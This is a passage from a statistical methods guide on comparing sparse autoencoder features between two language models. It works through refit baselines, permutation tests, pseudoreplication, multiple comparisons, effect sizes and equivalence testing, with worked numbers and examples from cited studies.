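Everything else should stay the same, including details that papers rarely include. In *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*, Baker and Li (2025) compared two SAE programs whose loss functions are algebraically identical. The programs gave different results until Baker and Li matched five details of the code, such as the initial length of the decoder vectors. Changing any one of these details moved at least one measure by more than seven times the spread between seeds. A laboratory that fits P's dictionaries with one program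 and Q's with another could therefore mistake a difference between the programs for a difference between the models.

Each dictionary also needs its own starting weights, even when the dictionaries belong to different models. The laboratory applies one similarity measure to every pair, using the same text, layer, matching rule and threshold. If the score depends on the direction of the search, as with nearest neighbours, the laboratory can average the scores from the two directions. Chen and colleagues score a statistic only if its standard deviation across reruns is larger than the last decimal place they report, because otherwise a difference caused by rounding could look like a significant effect.

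### Measuring the gap

Suppose the laboratory fits four dictionaries to P and four to Q, each with a different seed. The eight dictionaries form 28 pairs.

| Pair | Number of pairs | Mean similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Two fits to P | 6 | 0.62 |
| Two fits to Q | 6 | 0.58 |
| One fit to P and one to Q | 16 | 0.55 |
| Two random dictionaries | – | 0.10 |

The gap is the mean within-model similarity minus the mean between-model similarity:

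$$G = \frac{\bar{s}_{PP} + \bar{s}_{QQ}}{2} - \bar{s}_{PQ} = \frac{0.62 + 0.58}{2} - 0.55 = 0.05$$

The chance floor puts this number in proportion. The refit baseline is 0.60, so the between-model score stands at

$$\frac{0.55 - 0.10}{0.60 - 0.10} = 90\%$$

of the way from the floor to the baseline. The 90% describes the score and doesn't mean that the models share 90% of their features.

Refitting only one of the models would give the wrong gap. With P's refits alone it would be 0.07, and with Q's alone 0.03. Q's dictionaries are less reproducible than P's, and this lowers their similarity to P's dictionaries too. To see why the average corrects for this, suppose that dictionary $i$ has a quality $q_i$ that raises or lowers its similarity to every other dictionary:

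$$s_{ij} = m + q_i + q_j$$

The mean similarity is then $m + 2\bar{q}_P$ within P, $m + 2\bar{q}_Q$ within Q and $m + \bar{q}_P + \bar{q}_Q$ between them. The quality terms cancel in $G$, which is zero if the models have the same features.

The correction works less well when the two baselines are far apart. If fitting noise multiplies similarities instead of adding to them, two models with the same features should have a between-model score of $\sqrt{\bar{s}_{PP}\,\bar{s}_{QQ}}$. In the example this is almost exactly 0.60. With baselines of 0.90 and 0.30 it would be 0.52, so the gap would be 0.08 even if the models had the same features. In that case, it would be better to improve the fits to Q before comparing the models.

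Reusing seeds can also hide a real gap. If the laboratory had used seeds 0 to 3 for both P and Q, four of the 16 between-model pairs would have started from identical weights. If this raised the similarity of those four pairs from 0.55 to 0.75, the between-model mean would be 0.60 and the gap would be zero.

### Reassigning runs to models

To test whether a gap of 0.05 could be due to chance, the laboratory can assume that the labels P and Q are arbitrary. It divides the eight dictionaries into two groups of four in every possible way and recomputes the gap each time. This requires no new training or matching, because the 28 pairwise similarities stay the same.

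There are 70 ways to choose four dictionaries out of eight. Swapping the names of the two groups doesn't change the gap, so there are 35 distinct splits:

| Split | Number of splits | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| The real one | 1 | 0.050 |
| One dictionary from each model changes places | 16 | 0.006 |
| Two dictionaries from each model change places | 18 | −0.008 |

The averages in the last two rows follow from the mean similarities above. Individual splits fall above or below these averages, so the result depends on how much the individual similarities vary. The p-value is the share of all 35 splits whose gap is at least as large as the real split's. If the real split has the largest gap, $p$ is 1/35, or about 0.029. If one other split has a gap at least as large, $p$ is 2/35, or about 0.057, which is above the usual 5% level.

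With four fits per model, $p$ can't fall below 0.029, however large the gap is. Only more fits can lower this limit. Chen and colleagues prove the same kind of limit for reruns.

| Fits per model | Distinct splits | Smallest possible p |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 35 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 126 | 0.008 |
| 6 | 462 | 0.002 |

A test with three fits per model can therefore never reach the 5% level. If the laboratory has only one fit to Q, it needs 19 fits to P to reach that level.

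A small $p$ is evidence that the two sets of dictionaries differ by more than refitting explains. This could be because Q's features are harder to recover, so the laboratory should report the two within-model means separately. The test also can't detect a bias shared by every fit, such as the one the L1 penalty causes in crosscoders.

### Pairs that share a run are not independent

The 28 similarities come from only eight dictionaries, so treating them as 28 independent observations is pseudoreplication, which means counting repeated measurements of one unit as if they were separate units. A researcher would make this mistake by shuffling the within-model and between-model labels across the similarities. There are about 30 million ways to label 12 similarities as within-model and 16 as between-model, so the smallest possible $p$ would be about 0.00000003. But almost none of these labellings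 corresponds to an assignment of dictionaries to models.

It also makes error bars too narrow. Suppose that the similarities among $n$ fits to P vary only because of the quality terms $q_i$, each with variance $\tau^2$. A single similarity then has variance $2\tau^2$. A researcher who treats the $n(n-1)/2$ pairs as independent would calculate the variance of their mean as

$$\frac{2\tau^2}{n(n-1)/2} = \frac{4\tau^2}{n(n-1)}$$

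The mean is $m + 2\bar{q}$, which has variance $4\tau^2/n$. The true standard error is therefore $\sqrt{n-1}$ times the calculated one. The ratio is 1.7 for four fits, 2.8 for the nine SAEs (36 pairs) of Paulo and Belrose, and 4.4 for 20 reruns. These ratios are upper limits, because some of the variation in real similarities is specific to each pair.

Pairs that share a feature may also not be independent, because an unusual feature is likely to affect all of its pairs. Li sampled 640 features in each setting and matched each one in the other four SAEs, which gives 2,560 pairs. To calculate confidence intervals, Li resampled the 640 features 2,000 times, keeping each feature's four pairs together. The intervals account for a different choice of features from the same five SAEs, but probably understate how much the results would change with five new SAEs.

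### More refits do not replace more training runs

Suppose the laboratory trains one model with each of two recipes and fits 20 dictionaries to each model. Its permutation test could give an extremely small $p$, which would be good evidence that these two models differ. But the laboratory would still have only one model per recipe to support a claim about the recipes.

The arithmetic is simplest for a score with one value per dictionary, such as the number of features that fire on code. If the laboratory trains $m$ models with a recipe, fits $r$ dictionaries to each and evaluates each dictionary $e$ times, the variance of the average is

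$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{train}}^2}{m} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{fit}}^2}{mr} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{eval}}^2}{mre}$$

Fitting more dictionaries per model shrinks the second and third terms but not the first. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.03 across training runs and 0.02 across dictionary fits, and evaluation noise is negligible. One model with 20 dictionaries gives a standard error of 0.030. Four models with one dictionary each give 0.018, so four fits spread over four models give a more precise estimate than 20 fits to one model.

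For the significance test, the laboratory should average all the dictionary similarities between two models into one number, then reassign whole models to recipes. If it reassigned individual dictionaries instead, it would again be testing the two models rather than the recipes. It could also apply one fixed dictionary to every model, as Chen and colleagues did, which removes the noise from refitting dictionaries but makes the result specific to that dictionary.

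### Evaluation noise is only part of the noise

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin measured the evaluation term alone, using the SAEBench test suite. Chanin ran each test five times with different seeds on one published SAE for Gemma 2 2B. The seeds changed only choices inside the test, such as which features it sampled.

| Test | Mean score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
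|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising attributes of text from five features | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Predicting firing from automated explanations | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Removing a false association by disabling 500 features | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| Damaging one classifier but not related ones by disabling 50 features | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

The last column applies to two SAEs evaluated once each. If one evaluation has standard deviation $\sigma$, the difference between two has standard deviation $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$. Chanin had to estimate $\sigma$ from five values, so the 95% limit comes from a t-distribution with four degrees of freedom, which gives 2.78 instead of the usual 1.96. The threshold is

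$$2.78 \times \sqrt{2}\; s \approx 3.93\,s$$

where $s$ is the estimated standard deviation. For the last test in the table, two SAEs would have to differ by almost as much as the average score itself.

Averaging several evaluations of each SAE lowers the threshold. Chanin's formula gives about $2.27\,s$ for three evaluations and $1.46\,s$ for five. The paper reports $1.6\,s$ and $1.0\,s$, which don't follow from the formula and are too low. The value of $s$ varied by up to a factor of two between SAEs, so a threshold measured on one SAE is only a rough guide for another.

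A difference above the threshold shows that two particular SAEs score differently, but retraining the same two designs might reverse their order. In a separate experiment, Chanin trained four variants of one SAE design with three training seeds each. On nine of the scores, a different variant scored best with each seed. If the best variant were random, this would happen on 37.5% of scores. The variants differed clearly enough to rule out chance on only seven of 34 scores, and four of those were basic measures of reconstruction.

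For comparisons between models, the refit baseline therefore has to include both evaluation noise and variation between fits. Evaluating each refit separately includes both. If the claim is meant to hold for other text, each evaluation also needs a new sample of text.

### The most different features out of thousands

Researchers often also want to know which features differ between the models. If they pick the 20 features with the worst matches in Q from the 10,000 in P's first dictionary, those 20 may not be concepts that Q lacks. Choosing the worst matches tends to select features that rarely recur in any dictionary, so most of the 20 might also be missing from a second dictionary fit to P.

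The reappearance probability of Gerasimov and colleagues provides a baseline for each feature. The laboratory counts how many of P's other dictionaries contain the feature and how many of Q's do. With four dictionaries per model, the result is strongest when the feature recurs in all three of P's other dictionaries and in none of Q's four.

Even this pattern can be chance. If every dictionary contains the feature with probability $p$, whichever model it comes from, the pattern has probability

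$$p^3(1-p)^4$$

which is at most 0.0084, at $p = 3/7$. Up to 84 of 10,000 features could therefore appear to belong to P alone. The real number should be lower, because many features recur almost always or almost never, but it could still fill a list of 20.

To keep the chance of any false alarm among 10,000 features below 5%, a simple correction requires a p-value below 0.05/10,000, or 0.000005, for each feature. Reaching that threshold takes 11 dictionaries per model. If a feature appears in 10 of the 21 other dictionaries, the chance that those are exactly the 10 fitted to P is 1/352,716, or about 0.000003.

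Choosing the candidates with one set of dictionaries and testing them with another takes less computation. For 20 candidates the required p-value is 0.0025, and five new fits to P and six new fits to Q can give a p-value as low as 1/462, or 0.0022. Baker and Li applied the same principle when setting the strength of one penalty. They chose it in pilot runs with a single seed and left those runs out of the final comparison.

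*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (Nasermoghadasi, 2026) describes a striking feature that didn't hold up. GPT-2 small had to complete 300 sentences with the name of the person who receives an object. One SAE feature, labelled "cryptographic keys" in a public catalogue, fired on average 56 times as strongly when the model failed as when it succeeded. The model did fail more often in sentences about "the keys", 75% to 93% of the time depending on the seed, compared with 7.5% for the other seven objects.

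However, the feature failed a test in which Nasermoghadasi disabled it, and the raw activations predicted failure as well as the top hundred features did. The top feature also changed with the seed. According to Chen and colleagues, 146 features passed a correction for multiple comparisons, and this one ranked first in only one of five seeded runs. Such a correction supports the claim that features are associated with failure, but not that a particular one matters most. The seeds probably changed the sentences and not the SAE, so refitting the SAE would have added more variation.

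### A detectable difference can be small

When seeds vary little, a test can detect differences too small to matter. Baker and Li trained 13 SAEs for each configuration, enough for a permutation test to give a p-value as low as 0.0000002. In one comparison, they matched three of the five code details that differed between their two programs. SAEs from one program then explained 0.828 of the variance on average, and SAEs from the other explained 0.846.

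They measured the separation with Cohen's $d$, the difference between the two means divided by the average standard deviation across seeds:

$$d = \frac{\bar{a} - \bar{b}}{\tfrac{1}{2}(s_a + s_b)}$$

The difference had a $d$ of 16.5, and none of four million random reassignments of the 26 runs produced a difference as large as the real one. By common conventions, a $d$ of 0.8 is already large. But Baker and Li point out that $d$ measures how cleanly two arms separate, not how much the difference matters. The standard deviation across seeds was only about 0.001, so a $d$ of 16.5 amounts to 1.8 percentage points of explained variance. Removing the penalty on firing strengths, which both programs applied, raised explained variance to 0.900, a change three times as large.

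If a more stable training method halved the seed variation, $d$ would double to 33, but the SAEs would be no more different. A comparison of P and Q should therefore report the gap, its position between the chance floor and the refit baseline, and the p-value. In the invented example, a $p$ of 0.029 would be evidence that the gap exists, and the 90% would show that it is small on the scale of this score.

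### Showing that a difference is negligible

After matching all five details, Baker and Li found a difference of 0.0003 in explained variance ($p = 0.39$). They describe this as a failure to detect a difference, not as a test of equivalence. A large p-value alone can't show whether the difference is tiny or the experiment is too noisy to find it.

An equivalence test reverses the null hypothesis. The researcher chooses a margin $\delta$, the largest difference that would not matter, and the null hypothesis is that the true difference is at least that large in either direction. If the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between $-\delta$ and $\delta$, the researcher can reject this hypothesis at the 5% level and conclude that the difference is negligible. The interval is 90% because the test consists of two one-sided tests at 5%, one for each end.

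Baker and Li's figures are precise enough to illustrate an equivalence test. With 13 runs per program and a standard deviation of about 0.001, the standard error of the difference is about 0.0004, and the 90% interval runs from roughly −0.0004 to 0.0010. The result would have passed with a margin of 0.005, because the whole interval lies between −0.005 and 0.005, but a researcher has to choose the margin before seeing the result.

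Only the upper end of the confidence interval matters for the gap between P and Q, because a negative gap has no useful meaning. The laboratory can estimate the standard error by leaving out one dictionary at a time and recomputing the gap. If the standard error is 0.01, the upper 95% limit is about 0.07, so the gap fails the equivalence test with a margin of 0.02 but passes with a margin of 0.10. With the wider margin, the laboratory could report without contradiction that the models differ and that the difference is negligible. The limit is rough because the standard error is uncertain with only four dictionaries per model.

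Choosing the margin is the hard part. If the laboratory has reruns of P, the typical gap between two of them is a natural choice, since any gap between P and Q below it is no larger than the typical effect of a new training seed. Without reruns, the laboratory could use the gap produced by a change whose effect on behaviour it already knows, such as a brief fine-tuning run that leaves the model's answers almost unchanged.

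A study that hasn't set a margin can still report the smallest effect it could have detected. Chen and colleagues calculate that their GRPO comparison could detect a shift in graph similarity of 0.0023 beyond the average shift between reruns, which is about a tenth of SFT's shift on the same scale. Finding no difference would mean little if their method never found one, so they also check that it detects the effect of at least one kind of training.

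### When retraining is too expensive

In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos fine-tuned language models to reason in Greek. They trained one configuration three times and measured accuracies of 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%, a standard deviation of 4.4 points. Every effect of data and recipe they had measured was smaller than the 7.7-point range, so they had to withdraw five conclusions they had already written.

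They then calculated how many runs per recipe it would take to detect a difference $\Delta$ at the 5% level with a 90% chance of success:

$$n \gtrsim 2\left(\frac{(1.96 + 1.28)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

With $\sigma = 4.4$ points, detecting a difference of 6.3 points takes about 11 runs per recipe, and detecting one of 3.2 points takes about 40. Both numbers exceeded the available budget. These estimates are also very uncertain, because $\sigma$ was estimated from only three runs and could plausibly be anywhere between 2.3 and 27.7 points. Across that range, detecting a difference of 6.3 points takes between 3 and about 400 runs per recipe.

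Kirouane and Petrocheilos instead relied on measures that changed far more with fine-tuning than between seeds. None of the 1,000 reasoning texts they checked from the base model was in Greek, but nearly all were in Greek after fine-tuning with any of the three seeds. The typical length fell from 1,010 words to between 132 and 152. They reported accuracy differences between single runs but didn't interpret them.

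This approach needs some caution, because a researcher who looks at many measures will find a few that happen to be stable across three seeds. It is most convincing when the effect is many times the observed spread, as with the length of the texts. The same three runs varied widely on another measure, with 3%, 10% and 41% of answers missing the requested final line.

Runs made for different purposes can sometimes serve as repeats. Kirouane and Petrocheilos trusted only one accuracy effect, a difference of 6.9 points between runs with and without a second phase of training. They estimated it from 15 separately trained runs, with a permutation p-value of 0.0008. This works only if the runs being compared differ systematically in the factor of interest and nothing else.

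Applying one public dictionary to both models, as Chopra did, takes the least compute of the ways to compare features, but the dictionary may describe the changed model less well. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026), a study of models trained on their own output, analyses this problem with a linear autoencoder, a simpler relative of the SAE that keeps the directions in which activations vary most. If those directions move, a frozen dictionary loses part of the signal. For example, if a dictionary covers one direction and the activations turn 30° away from it, the dictionary misses $\sin^2 30° = 25\%$ of their variance.

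Retraining the dictionary can restore reconstruction quality, but the same analysis gives no guarantee about individual features. A laboratory that keeps its dictionary frozen should therefore report the reconstruction error on both models. If the error is much higher on one model, the dictionary does not capture part of the difference between them.

The laboratory can also narrow its claim to whether P and Q differ as individual models, leaving the cause open. It can test this by fitting a few more dictionaries, which usually takes far less compute than retraining a language model. For questions about training in general, it can use models that others have already trained with several seeds, such as the 25 BERT models or the nine Pythia models that McCann compared. A baseline from a small model gives only a rough idea of the variation in a large one.

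Even a small group may be able to rerun light fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues roughly estimate that their original results took 35 GPU-hours, which may not include the GRPO training. One of their SFT runs took 29 training steps, and building a graph from a finished model took less than ten minutes.
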